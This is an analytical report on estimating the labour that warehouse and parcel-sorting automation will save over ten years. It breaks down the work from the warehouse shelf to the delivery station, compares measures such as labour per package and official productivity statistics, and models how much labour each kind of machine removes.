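# Forecasting how far automation will cut labour in warehouses and parcel sorting over ten years

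## Where does the labour go between the warehouse shelf and the doorstep?

Warehouse automation means using machines to store, move, pick, pack and sort goods that people would otherwise handle. Conveyors and sorting machines have done part of this work for decades. Since the 2010s, online retailers, especially Amazon, have added mobile robots that carry shelves and parcels around a building and, more recently, robotic arms that lift individual packages or items. Parcel carriers such as UPS, FedEx and the United States Postal Service (USPS) run similar equipment in their sorting centres. These companies expect to move more goods with the same number of workers or fewer. Any estimate of how much labour they will save has to start with what workers do now, because a machine that takes over one step can save only the hours people spent on that step.

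An online order usually passes through up to three kinds of building. A fulfilment centre holds the stock, and its workers pick and pack what customers order. A sorting hub sorts the parcels by destination and sends them on by truck. At a delivery station, the last building, workers sort parcels by route and hand them to drivers. Some parcels skip the hub. A smaller retailer may own only the warehouse and pay a carrier to handle the parcels after that.

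### Inside the fulfilment centre

A paperback on its way to one customer would start in a building like Amazon's centre in Kent, Washington, which can handle more than a million items a day. Stroh (2026) toured the centre for *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse*, published in Supply Chain Dive, and reports that about 3,500 people work there. Some of them unload trucks onto a conveyor. The goods then travel in plastic totes to a station where an employee stows them, putting each item into a free space on a pod, a tall shelving unit that a wheeled robot has carried over. When the pod is full enough, the robot drives it away and another robot brings the next one.

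Stowing items on warehouse shelves takes a lot of labour. In *Stow*, a paper from Amazon Robotics, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report that people do it by hand more than 14 billion times a year, and that they averaged 243 items an hour, or about 15 seconds each. If the same rate held everywhere, that would be some 58 million hours a year. This excludes the people who keep the stowers supplied. Birenbaum's 2018 MIT thesis, *Inbound supply chain optimization with ship-mode variation in a fixed-capacity fulfillment center*, found that only about 65% of inbound department hours in Amazon's robotic centres went to stowing itself. The rest went to supporting jobs such as removing cardboard and managing containers. Combining the two sources gives about 23 seconds of human work per item before anyone has ordered it, though this is a loose estimate because they are seven years apart. Amazon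 now has robots that stow, but one person for every three robots still checks each item for damage and feeds it in.

When the order arrives, a robot fetches the right pod, a projector lights up the right compartment, and an employee takes the book out and drops it into a tote. In most of the world's warehouses, according to *Picking Operations in Warehouses with Dynamically Arriving Orders* (2024), pickers instead travel round the shelves with a cart. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes arrangements in between, including robots that follow a picker and carry the load back, robots that bring bins instead of whole shelves, and a few robots that do the picking themselves, though only for a narrow range of goods such as shoeboxes.

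Published figures for picking's share of the work cluster around 60%, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem for Large Instances* (2020) puts picking at up to 60% of all labour activity. The 2024 paper on arriving orders puts it at up to 60–70% of operating costs, which include more than wages. Kokhahi and Kurz (2025), in *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system*, give 65% of operating costs for picking and replenishment (refilling the shelves) combined. The usual textbook figure is 55%. All of these come from older literature that researchers still cite, and they seem to fit buildings where pickers walk. The most precise estimate they support is about "somewhat more than half, in a manual warehouse".

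The 2020 paper also breaks down how pickers spend their time. The right-hand column below multiplies that breakdown by the 60% figure to show what share of the whole building's labour each activity would take.

| What the picker is doing | Share of picking time | Share of all labour in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 55% | 33% |
| Searching | 15% | 9% |
| Taking the item out | 10% | 6% |
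| Paperwork and other | 20% | 12% |

Walking accounts for a third of the labour inside the warehouse. Lifting items off the shelf, the task most people imagine a robot arm taking over, accounts for about 6%. That is why robots that carry shelves, which reduce walking, came first.

If robots that bring pods to pickers had eliminated all travelling and searching, a picker would work more than three times as fast, but Kokhahi and Kurz put the gain at up to double. Presumably some of the freed time goes to waiting for the next pod, or to scanning. Suppose picking speed doubles in a building that used to need 100 hours of labour, 60 of them for picking. Picking falls to 30 hours, the building's total to 70, and picking's share to 43%. Applying the 60% figure to a robotic building therefore overstates what a better picking robot could save there. Picking is still expensive, though. *Algorithm for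 Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023), by Amazon staff, describes its labour as a large fraction of operating costs.

Packing comes next. In Kent, conveyors send single-item and multi-item orders to different areas. A machine can measure the paperback and wrap it in the right amount of material. If the customer also ordered a mug, an employee packs the two together while software suggests a box size and a dispenser supplies the tape. At Amazon's centre in Wilmington, Delaware, people pack the boxes by hand and a machine sticks on the label, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*.

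Shares for these other steps are rougher still. In a manual warehouse, receiving is conventionally put at about 10% of operating costs and putting goods away at about 15%. With picking at 55%, that leaves a fifth for checking, packing and shipping together. Packers walk little, so robots that eliminate walking save them little time, and packing's share should be higher in a robotic warehouse. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on steering warehouse robots around each other, describes mobile robots carrying the totes while people still pick and pack, because items vary so much in size, shape and wrapping that current grippers cannot handle every product reliably.

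One more group of workers isn't part of any step. The robots in Kent run inside a fenced area, and amnesty floor monitors restart the ones that stall and clear whatever is blocking them. ("Amnesty" is Amazon's word for items that fall on the floor.) These jobs exist only because of the robots, and their hours are easy to leave out of a labour calculation.

### The hub and the station

A large fulfilment centre does some sorting before its parcels leave. Fortune (2024) reported from an Amazon site in Mt. Juliet, where an arm called Robin picked envelopes off a pile by suction, one at a time, and set each on a small wheeled robot. The robot drove to the exit docks, and people loaded the orders onto a truck. Amazon describes another arm, Cardinal, that reads a package's label and places the package in the correct cart for the truck.

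The work in a sorting hub is much the same, at larger scale. Workers unload trailers, then a person or a machine lifts parcels out of a jumbled stream and places them one at a time on the sorter, a step the trade calls induction. The sorter reads each label and sends the parcel down the chute for its destination, where workers load it into an outgoing trailer. Sorting itself was the easy part to mechanise, and most of the human work now comes before and after it.

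Robot arms have made headway at induction. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) compares versions of software on arms like Robin, with a million inductions for each version. Its main measure is the missed pick, in which the arm fails to move a package from the conveyor to its target. It also counts how often the arm could find no workable grip and how often it lifted several packages at once. In Wilmington, about two dozen arms do this job, and WHYY reports that robots sort about 80% of the packages on average.

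That 80% is a share of packages, which is a poor guide to hours. Estimating the effect on hours requires knowing how a hub's labour divides between unloading, induction and loading, and carriers don't seem to publish that. If induction took a quarter of a hub's hours, arms that inducted 80% of the parcels could save at most 20% of the hours, before subtracting the time people spend looking after the arms. If induction took a tenth, the ceiling would be 8%. Anyone forecasting hub labour has to assume a figure for induction's share of hours, and should say that it is an assumption.

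Delivery stations are the least mechanised of the three. GeekWire reports that they remain mostly manual even at Amazon, where workers often sort parcels by hand, load them into bags and set the bags out in the order and place where each driver will collect them. Amazon is testing machines for this work. No breakdown of hours by step seems to be public here either, but with so little machinery in the building, people do nearly all the work of moving the paperback from the truck to the van.

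### One piece at a time

Sending a book to a bookshop takes far less work than sending it to a household. A shop orders a full case, which a worker (or sometimes a machine, since cases are sturdy and rectangular) moves in one lift. Households order only a few items at a time. Rimélé (2021), in *E-commerce warehousing*, cites an average of 1.6 items per order at Amazon.

Sending 25 copies of an item to a shop takes one visit to one warehouse location, one lift, one label and one delivery. Sending 25 copies to households takes 25 separate lifts. At 1.6 items an order, it also means about 16 orders to pack and label, and about 16 parcels to put through the hub and the station. Warehouses save some walking by batching, where a picker with several bins on the cart collects several orders in one trip, but this doesn't reduce the labour in packing or any later step.

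Lucas Systems, which sells warehouse software, wrote in 2019 that e-commerce takes 15 times as much labour, but did not show how it calculated the figure. The figure is close to the ratio of parcels above, but hours may not rise in proportion to parcels, so it is safer to conclude only that e-commerce takes more labour. This complicates forecasting because a company can get better at every task and still use more hours per unit of goods if its customers shift from cases to single pieces.

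Stowing and picking take time per item, while everything after packing takes time per parcel. At 1.6 items to an order, the 23 seconds of inbound work on the paperback therefore becomes about 37 seconds for the average parcel.

### The peak

Parcel volume surges before Christmas, straining sorting, transport and delivery at once, and a wave of returned packages follows, according to *Service Performance During the Fiscal Year 2026 Peak Mailing Season* by USPS OIG, the Postal Service's internal watchdog. On Cyber Monday in 2016, the manager of an Amazon centre in DuPont, Washington, told GeekWire that the company got as many people into the building as it could. For the 2025 holidays, Amazon planned to hire 250,000 additional people, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*, or about one for every five in its US workforce of 1.2 million. Amazon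 would not say how many of the jobs were temporary.

An employer can hire people for an eight-week surge, but an operator who buys enough robot arms for December will have many of them idle in March. The sensible course is to buy enough machines for roughly ordinary volume and handle the rest by hand. Managers at Wilmington do this by opening the manual sorting stations only when the arms have reached their limit. People therefore handle the extra parcels in December, so a figure such as 80% for the average package will be too high for the busiest weeks.

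Seasonal hiring is a poor gauge of automation, however. The Postal Service was recently hiring 14,000 temporary workers for the peak, down from 40,000 a few years before, but some of that labour had only moved to the permanent payroll. FreightWaves' *USPS reports 5.7% decline in parcel volumes, $9B loss* explains that the service began converting 232,000 "precareer" (entry-grade) employees to full-time positions in 2020, and so needs fewer extra workers in December.

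### Where the building ends

At the delivery station, a driver collects the paperback along with other parcels and delivers them to one address after another. Drivers spend most of their time on the road or walking to the door. More than 300,000 drivers have completed virtual-reality training for Amazon deliveries since 2022. That total includes drivers who have since left, but it gives a sense of scale. Amazon's employee numbers leave out most drivers because they work for contractors.

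Suppose, for illustration, that a driver delivers 25 parcels an hour and that the hub and the station together put one minute of work into each parcel. The driver spends 2.4 minutes on each one, nearly ten times what a stower spends on an item, so the total from the hub onwards is 3.4 minutes. A company that halved its *sorting labour*, the hours it takes to get parcels sorted inside buildings, would save half a minute per parcel. Its *parcel labour*, which includes the driving, would fall by only about 15%. Headlines about parcel robots tend to confuse the two.

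Official totals can mislead in the same way. USPS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Integrated Financial Plan* lists 1,123 million work hours for 101.5 billion pieces of mail and packages, or about 40 seconds a piece. Volume in the plan falls by 6.6% from the year before but hours fall by only about 1%, so hours per piece rise by roughly 6%. A likely cause is that letter carriers have to cover their routes whether they bring three letters to a house or two. Hours per piece can therefore rise even if the sorting machines perform as well as before, and a total that combines carriers with sorters can't show the machines' effect on labour.

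A forecast of warehouse and sorting labour therefore has to stop at the station door. Up to that point, it should count the hours of everyone involved, including conveyor workers, repair crews, contract staff and people who help stuck robots remotely. Dividing those hours by the number of packages gives labour hours per package. The forecast should then estimate how many human hours the same paperback will need in ten years if it passes through the same three buildings to the same address.

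## How is labour per package measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Labour per package is hours worked divided by packages handled, but few companies publish it. Operators, equipment sellers and government statisticians mostly use other measures, and the same building can show a large change on one and almost none on another. US official statistics even show warehouse productivity falling sharply during years when owners were installing many robots.

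### One building, before and after

A hypothetical building handles 10,000 packages a week with 1,000 hours of labour, or six minutes a package. The operator installs robots, and volume grows to 12,000 packages a week. Floor workers now put in 700 hours a week, and technicians and remote staff who help stuck robots put in another 80.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
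| Direct hours (workers on the floor) | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| All hours | 1,000 | 780 | −22% |
| Direct labour per package | 6.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −42% |
| All labour per package | 6.0 minutes | 3.9 minutes | −35% |

Every line is correct. A robot seller would want to quote the 42%, which ignores the people who keep the robots running. An accountant comparing two payrolls would find 22%, because the building handles a fifth more packages and handling the extra ones took some of the time saved. The operator could announce that it had avoided 420 hours a week, because 12,000 packages would have taken 1,200 hours at the old six minutes each, and the building used 780.

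The 35% fall in labour hours per package is the figure to use in a forecast because it measures effective labour, meaning everyone's hours. That includes the hours of remote helpers, wherever they work and whoever employs them.

Even this measure doesn't account for how many items are in a package or how hard people work. At 23 seconds of inbound work per item, growth in the average order from 1.6 items to 2 would add about 9 seconds a parcel, even if nobody worked more slowly. If managers set a faster pace, hours per package fall without any new machines, and a before-and-after comparison at a site that also added robots will attribute that fall to the robots.

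Units per hour is the inverse of labour per package, and usually measures how many items one person handles in an hour on a single task. Managers like it because they can read it straight off a scanner, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't scan. Amazon's stowers averaged 243 items an hour, but the rate is only about 158 when the rest of the inbound department is counted. Units per hour also makes percentage improvements look larger. In the invented building, packages per direct hour rise from 10 to 17.1, a gain of 71%, which is the same improvement as the 42% fall in direct labour per package. A reader can easily mistake "productivity up 71%" for a 71% cut in labour.

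Throughput is the number of packages a machine, line or building handles per hour, regardless of how many people work there. If the invented building runs for 100 hours a week, its throughput rises from 100 packages an hour to 120. It would have risen by the same amount if the operator had bought no equipment and hired 20% more workers.

Unit labour cost is labour pay divided by output. If floor workers cost $25 an hour and technicians and remote helpers cost $40, unit labour cost falls 31%, from $2.50 a package before the robots to about $1.73 after. This is slightly less than the 35% fall in hours because technicians and remote helpers cost more per hour than floor workers. If pay also rose by a fifth over the same period, unit labour cost would fall by only 17%, even though the robots saved the same number of hours.

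Cost per piece includes the machines as well as labour and, in a full count, rent and power. If the robots cost $6,000 a week to own and run, labour and robots together cost about $2.23 a package at the original pay, only 11% less than before. Operators will look at cost per piece when deciding whether to buy robots, so it matters a good deal for how fast robots spread, but it is a poor guide to how much labour they replace.

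Companies with many buildings often publish an automated share, the percentage of their volume that passes through automated buildings. Suppose the operator has a second building that also handles 12,000 packages a week, but by hand, at six minutes each. The automated share is 50%. Average labour across the two buildings is 4.95 minutes a package, 17.5% less than when both were manual. Calculating the 17.5% from the 50% requires knowing how much labour the robots save in the building where they are installed.

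Headcount, the number of people on the payroll, can also mislead, because it depends on how many hours each person works and who employs them. At 40 hours a week, the building needed 25 people before the robots and needs 19.5 after. If the operator then moved everyone to 30-hour weeks, it would need 26, so headcount would rise even though labour had fallen by 22%. If the technicians and helpers worked for the robot maker, the operator's payroll would list 17.5 people at 40 hours, and the other two would appear in the robot maker's accounts. The operator's payroll also omits the agency workers it uses every December.

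Avoided hires are workers a firm says it would have needed without automation. The 420 avoided hours come to 10.5 people, but only 220 of those hours were ever worked. The other 200 are a guess at how long the 2,000 extra packages would have taken without automation. If the manual building would have improved by an ordinary 5% anyway, the avoided hours drop to 360. If the extra customers came only because the robots made the service cheaper, the operator would never have needed workers for their packages, and 220 is the fairer number. Entrepreneur reports that Amazon aims to replace 600,000 future hires with robots, which is also a count of avoided hires.

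### What the official figures have

The main source for whole industries is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), released on 26 August, gives labour productivity, which is output divided by the hours worked by everyone in the industry. The table shows the annual changes. The postal figures are for years ending in September.

| | Output per hour, 2025 | Output per hour, yearly, 2019–2025 | Output, yearly, 2019–2025 | Hours, yearly, 2019–2025 |
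|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing and storage | +1.4% | −4.1% | +2.5% | +6.8% |
| Couriers and messengers | −8.5% | −3.6% | +1.3% | +5.1% |
| Postal Service | −6.7% | −4.4% | −5.0% | −0.6% |

The warehousing figures compound to a 48% rise in hours and a 16% rise in output from 2019 to 2025. Output per hour therefore fell by about 22%, which means each unit of output took 29% more labour. In couriers and messengers, the industry of the private parcel carriers, output per hour fell by 20%.

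At the Postal Service, hours hardly moved while output shrank, as one would expect with fixed delivery routes. (The service also tracks productivity for individual sorting operations, a much better guide to its machines.)

Unit labour cost is hourly pay divided by output per hour. Couriers' hourly pay rose 2.7% in 2025 while their output per hour fell 8.5%, so unit labour cost rose 12.2%, the largest increase among the 30 service industries in the release. In warehousing, hourly pay rose 2.0% and output per hour rose 1.4%, so unit labour cost rose 0.6%.

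Like a company payroll, official hours for the warehousing industry leave out agency workers and outside contractors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists contract employment services among the factors that can affect its productivity figures. The industry's recorded hours rise when a warehouse replaces agency workers with its own staff and fall when it hands robot repair to the manufacturer, even if the total hours worked stay the same.

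### The August revision

Figures published a year earlier showed steeper declines. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity business cycle trends in selected service-providing industries* (2025), output per hour fell 7.4% a year in warehousing from 2019 to 2024, the steepest drop of 31 industries, and 5.8% a year for couriers. With 2025 excluded to cover the same years, the new series shows declines of about 5.2% a year for warehousing and 2.6% for couriers. The postal figure barely changes, from 4.0% to about 3.9%.

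For warehousing, nearly all of the change comes from one year of revenue data. The August release added a new annual survey and the 2022 Economic Census, in which the Census Bureau counts all businesses every five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing* now shows warehousing revenue growing by 14.3% in 2023, whereas the Bureau's June 2025 figure for that year was 0.8%.

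Prices rose by about 10% in 2023 in both versions of the data, so real output grew by roughly 4% in the new version, compared with an 8% fall in the old one. Hours fell by about 3%. The old Bureau of Labor Statistics series showed output per hour falling by 5.4% that year, while the new data imply a rise of about 7%. The Bureau's revised productivity index for general warehousing, the largest part of the industry, also turned upward in 2023, rising from 67.3 to 73.5 (2017 = 100).

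So the average of −4.1% a year doesn't describe any part of the period well. The annual changes compound to a fall in output per hour of roughly 27% between 2019 and 2022 and a rise of about 7% since. Hours worked also stopped growing in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing* lists 3.69 billion hours in 2022 and 3.64 billion in 2025. The recovery isn't necessarily due to robots, because companies that hired in a hurry to handle the pandemic's online orders and later shed the surplus workers would produce the same pattern without any new machines.

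Before the revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* showed output per hour doubling between 1992 and 2014, then losing the entire gain by 2024. More than half of the loss came between 2014 and 2019, before the pandemic. Yet Amazon had bought Kiva, the maker of its shelf-carrying robots, in 2012, and reportedly had 200,000 robots at work by 2019.

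Extending the trend gives very different forecasts depending on the edition. If productivity fell 7.4% a year for another ten years, the labour needed per unit of output would more than double. At the revised rate of −4.1%, it would rise 52%. If productivity instead grew 1.4% a year, as it did in 2025, labour per unit would fall 13%. Before using any of these rates, it makes sense to check what measure of output the Bureau divides by hours.

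### Dollars instead of packages

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures warehousing output by adjusting the industry's revenue for price changes, known as deflating, rather than by counting packages. If revenue grows 15% and prices grow 10%, real output has grown about 4.5%. According to the BLS's *Industry Productivity Measures*, revenue comes from Census Bureau surveys, while hours come mainly from the BLS's own survey of employers and a survey of households. Errors can therefore come from the price index, or from the two sets of surveys covering different buildings.

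The price index looks unreliable. In older figures for general warehousing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded price growth of 0.0% in both 2019 and 2020, then 6.3% in 2021 and 15.9% in 2022. The index probably missed some price changes in the first two years. If price increases from before 2020 entered the index late, part of the productivity fall in 2021 and 2022 belongs to earlier years, and measuring from 2019 makes the decline look too steep.

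The current version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Transportation and Warehousing* shows prices rising 34% in total over 2021, 2022 and 2023. If the true figure were 25%, the six-year fall in output per hour would still be about 17%, instead of 22%.

The mismatch in which buildings the figures cover is worse. Warehousing employers paid their workers $125.6 billion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Compensation for Transportation and Warehousing*. The Bureau put the industry's whole output that year at $58.8 billion before the revision, and the revised growth rates bring it to roughly $67 billion. An industry can't pay its workers nearly twice what it earns, so the hours and pay must include buildings whose revenue the output figure leaves out.

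The National Academies' *Measuring Retail Employment and Labor Productivity* (2021) explains how the figures can disagree. Until the 1990s, US statisticians counted a retailer's own warehouse as part of retail. The industry codes introduced in 1997 classify a building by what goes on inside it, so the same warehouse and its workers' hours now count as warehousing. The sales stay in retail, because shoppers pay the retailer. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also keep separate lists of businesses, which the law largely prevents them from comparing, and they can put the same building in different industries.

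Online retail has made this matter more. Mandel (2020), in *Pre-Pandemic Retail and Warehouse Productivity and Hours Growth, and Post-Pandemic Implications*, compared lists of fulfilment centres with county employment records and found that most centres serving many sellers, including Amazon's, are classified as warehousing. Indiana and Ohio had classified theirs as online shopping but were gradually switching them to warehousing. Each switch would add thousands of workers to the warehousing employment count at once, whether or not the centre's revenue was also reclassified.

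The mismatch between hours and revenue distorts growth rates only if its size changes. The Bureau's figures imply that pay rose from about 1.6 times measured output in 2019 to about 1.9 times in 2025, which is consistent with the industry's figures gaining hours without the matching revenue. This doesn't prove that the mismatch grew, because pay can also rise faster than prices when hours and revenue cover the same buildings, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.7 as far back as 1992.

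Mandel raised a good objection to this idea. If parent companies were booking the output of their fulfilment centres, productivity growth in retail should have sped up. Instead it slowed, from 3.8% a year in the previous business cycle to 2.3% between 2007 and 2019. Retail is so big, at 25 billion paid hours in 2019 against 2.3 billion in warehousing, that a transfer large enough to pull down the warehousing figures might barely change the retail ones. But productivity growth also slowed in online shopping and mail order, from 14.7% a year to 6.0%, and that industry is much smaller, so its size can't explain why the transfer doesn't show up.

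The explanation fits the years since better. Output per hour at nonstore retailers, which are mostly online sellers, rose 12.8% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). Missing revenue probably accounts for part of the decline after 2019, but it is less clear that it accounts for the earlier decline.

None of this helps explain the Postal Service's figures, because it supplies its own counts of what it handles. That is probably why the revision barely changed its series. Its measured decline is real in the sense that it now handles fewer pieces per hour worked.

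The doubts about revenue apply fully to couriers. Their measured output per hour has fallen 2.3% a year since 1987, a total drop of nearly 60%. Couriers have shifted from urgent documents towards cheap home deliveries, and the price index may not have captured that change. This is a more plausible explanation than a fall of more than half in parcels moved per hour, given that networks now have scanners and automatic sorters.

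### Cases and single items

People in the trade usually give a different explanation. Birtwell, chief operating officer of Lucas Systems, argued in a column that the apparent decline came from online orders. Shipping goods as single pieces takes more labour than shipping them in full cases, so a warehouse needs more hours to ship the same goods as online sales grow. He also said that lines picked per hour (a line is one product on one order) were rising steadily over the same period. He gave no figures over time to support this, and his company sells software for pickers, but his reasoning is sound.

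The shift to online orders could be big enough to explain the rise in labour per unit of warehousing output, which was 33% between 2013 and 2018 in the old official series. Suppose handling goods piece by piece takes *R* times the labour of handling them by the case, and a share *s* of goods goes out piece by piece. Average labour per unit of goods is then proportional to 1 + *s*(*R* − 1). Birtwell gives the online share of retail sales as 5.8% in 2013 and 10.2% when he wrote. If *s* is the online share and *R* is 15, as Lucas claims for online orders, labour per unit rises by 34%.

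That match is unreliable because it depends on the unexplained ratio of 15. With a ratio of 5, the shift adds only 14%, less than half of the official rise. The online share of retail sales also differs from the online share of what leaves these warehouses, which hold goods for factories and wholesalers too. And the mix cannot shift in a building that ships only online orders.

Birtwell assumed that the Bureau measures warehouse productivity as the value of goods shipped per hour, but it measures what warehouses earn for their services per hour. A contract warehouse that charges by the pick earns far more for 25 single picks than for one case, so its revenue should rise along with its hours, and output per hour need not fall.

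The shift to single items can lower the official figure only in some other way. The price index might count the larger bill as inflation, even though the customer is buying more service. Or the retailer might own the warehouse, which then has no revenue to record, and this is the mismatch again.

Birtwell thought the official data covered essentially third-party logistics firms, which store and ship goods for other companies. If he were right, revenue and hours would match and his explanation would be at its weakest. Mandel's evidence on where fulfilment centres are counted suggests he was wrong about the coverage, which would make his explanation stronger.

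The mix of orders affects labour hours per package, so anyone comparing a building in 2025 with the same building in 2035 needs to hold items per package constant or report the change in that figure separately. Neither is possible with the official series.

### Work that shoppers used to do

Some of the paid work in a fulfilment centre used to be done by shoppers for free. In a shop, customers travel to the goods, take them off the shelf, queue and carry them home. When they order online, paid pickers, packers and drivers do most of that. Mandel calculated that Americans spent 49 billion unpaid hours shopping in 2003, about twice the paid hours in retail.

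He then used the government's time-use survey to track time spent shopping, leaving out groceries, petrol and restaurant food. It fell from 2.78 hours a week per person in 2007 to 2.03 in 2018, a drop of 27%. If people had still shopped for 2.78 hours a week in 2018, they would have spent another 10.5 billion hours shopping that year. Paid hours in warehousing and courier work together grew by only about 1.4 billion between 2007 and 2019.

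To bring those hours into the productivity figures, Mandel tried two methods. One credits retail with the value of the time it saves its customers:

(output − *w* × (*H* − *H*₀)) ÷ *M*

Here *M* is paid hours, *H* is the time households spent shopping, *H*₀ is the time they would have spent with their 2007 habits, and *w* is the value of an hour. If *w* is $42.30, the average hourly pay and benefits in US business, the saving in 2018 is $444 billion. The other method leaves output unchanged and adds shoppers' hours to the labour input, weighted by what those hours would cost.

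For retail, couriers and warehousing combined (excluding petrol stations and grocers), measured productivity grew 1.9% a year from 2007 to 2018. Including the credit for saved time raises that to 2.9%, and counting shoppers as labour raises it to 3.6%.

The size of the adjustment depends heavily on *w*, as Mandel says. Few people value their shopping time at $42 an hour, and some enjoy shopping. About a third of the fall in shopping time had happened by 2009, during a recession and while Amazon was still fairly small, so online ordering can't have caused all of it. Even at a much lower value of time, the direction of the adjustment is the same, because households cut more hours of shopping than warehouses and couriers added in work.

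This explains why warehouses employ so many more people, but not, by itself, why each hour of their work produces less. When a warehouse is paid to do work that shoppers used to do, its hours and output both rise. Its measured productivity falls only if the new work brings in less revenue per hour than its existing work, or none.

Paid work has also moved from shops to warehouses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expanded Retail Sector* describes experimental figures that combine the two by leaving retail output unchanged and adding some of the hours worked in transport and warehousing. Nobody knows what share of those hours serves shops and their customers, so the Bureau tried 10%, 50% and 100%.

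| Output per hour, yearly change | 2007–2019 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail alone | +2.6% | +4.8% |
| Plus 10% of transport and warehousing hours | +2.5% | +4.5% |
| Plus 50% | +2.2% | +3.6% |
| Plus 100% | +2.0% | +2.8% |

Adding every hour is certainly too much, because the sector includes airlines and railways, but productivity rises even then. Paid labour per dollar of goods sold was therefore falling along the whole route from supplier to customer, in the years when warehousing on its own had its worst results. A version that adds only courier hours runs to 2023, with productivity growth of 3.8% a year for retail alone and 3.3% with all courier hours included. The Bureau thought 10% of courier hours was a reasonable share to include. That seems low for an industry that delivers online orders, perhaps because the estimate draws on spending by retailers' own support operations, but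 the result hardly depends on the share chosen.

These experiments are the best evidence against taking the warehousing decline at face value, but they are weaker evidence that handling a package takes less work. Retail output is gross sales adjusted for inflation, as the National Academies set out, so it includes the value of the goods themselves. If customers buy a better television, the price index counts the improvement as more output, and output per hour rises even though someone still has to lift one box. Spending on goods also boomed between 2019 and 2022, and shops and warehouses could meet that demand partly by using existing buildings more intensively.

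Much of the unpaid picking that shoppers do in stores has not yet moved to warehouses. Before the pandemic, according to Mandel, Americans bought less than 3% of their groceries online, and the time they spent on grocery shopping had not fallen since 2007. Online grocery orders usually hold many more items than the 1.6 in an average Amazon order. If more grocery shopping passes through warehouses over the next ten years, labour per order could rise while labour per item falls, so a forecast in hours per package would need an explicit assumption about the number of items per package.

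## Which tasks can machines do, and how much labour does each remove?

Makers of warehouse robots usually advertise speed, but a fast machine saves little labour if people have to feed it, watch it and handle whatever it can't. The saving in one building depends on four numbers for each step of the work:

share of labour removed = sum over all steps of *s* × *c* × *d* × (1 − *a*)

Here *s* is the step's share of the building's hours, and *c* is task coverage, the share of items at that step that the machine can handle. *d* is the share of direct work the machine saves on those items. *a* is the support hours it adds, for repairs, jams and remote help, per hour of direct work it saves. *a* rises with the assist rate, which is how often a person has to step in. A machine that needs 30 seconds of help once every 100 items adds 0.3 seconds of support per item.

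Suppose stowing takes 15% of a building's hours. A perfect stowing machine would handle every item (*c* = 1), need nobody to feed it (*d* = 1) and never break down (*a* = 0). It would save 15% of the building's labour, the most any stowing machine could save, however fast it ran. A machine that covered 80% of items, saved half the direct work on them and added 0.2 hours of support per hour saved would save 4.8%.

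### Sorters, shelf robots and packing machines

A cross-belt sorter is a loop of small carts, each topped with a short conveyor belt that runs sideways to drop the parcel down its chute. A tilt-tray sorter tips a tray instead. Without such a machine, a worker reads every label and carries every parcel to the right cage.

In an invented example, people each sort 250 parcels an hour by hand, so 10,000 parcels an hour take 40 people. If one person can place 1,000 an hour on a sorter, the same volume takes ten people, so *d* is 75%. Two more people clearing jams and retyping unreadable addresses would make *a* about 0.07. The work left over is feeding the sorter, emptying the chutes and handling parcels too big, heavy or round for the belt. Big hubs have had sorters for years, so their current hours already reflect this saving and a forecast shouldn't count it again. 龙华网's *热浪中的快递分拣新工友* (2026),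 a local news report from Shenzhen, notes that cross-belt sorters are expensive and require operators to rebuild the line around them, which is an obstacle for smaller sites.

Robots that carry shelves to a standing picker are the next most mature technology. In the earlier example, doubling each picker's speed cut a manual warehouse's labour by 30%, not counting the people who restart stalled robots. No other single machine seems likely to save a manual warehouse as much.

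The picker sets the pace in such a system, as long as the next shelf is always waiting. In the warehouse that Kokhahi and Kurz simulated, a robot moves at one metre a second and needs 8 seconds to lift a shelf and 3 to release it. It therefore takes a robot 71 seconds to bring a shelf 25 metres, wait 10 seconds while the picker works and take the shelf back. Keeping that picker busy would take about seven robots.

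Newer systems bring workers plastic totes instead of whole shelves. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of robot, one that carries several totes per trip and one that climbs the racks. The paper gives 20 to 70 robots and 8 to 25 stations as typical of a large installation, or fewer than three robots per station. At the station, a person still takes each item out of a tote and puts it in the box for the right order.

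In simulated warehouses, the paper's scheduling software cut tote movements by 8–12% on one type of system and by more than 30% on the other, compared with rule-based methods. This mostly reduces the number of robots needed, and it saves labour only where pickers had been idle waiting for totes.

Automatic packing machines measure an item, cut cardboard or paper to fit, fold it round the item, seal it and add a label. A person usually places the items on the infeed. Suppose a packer makes 100 boxes an hour by hand, and a machine makes 500 with one person loading it. For the orders the machine can take, *d* is 80%. The machine saves four hours of packing for every hour it runs, so if a helper spends a quarter of each hour restocking cardboard and clearing jams, *a* is about 0.06.

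The main weakness of these machines is the share of orders they can pack, since they suit single items with regular shapes. Orders average 1.6 items, so at least 40% must contain just one item, because if fewer did, the average would be higher. But some of those items are too fragile or oddly shaped for the machines. Orders with several items also take a person longer to pack, so a machine that takes half the orders probably takes less than half the packing hours.

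### Arms that sort parcels and robots that unload trucks

Robotic arms such as Amazon's Robin take over induction at the entrance to a sorter. Software uses a camera image of the pile to propose several places where Robin's suction cups could grip, and a model trained on the results of past picks estimates the chance that each will work (*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, 2023). *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day and has handled more than 2 billion in total.

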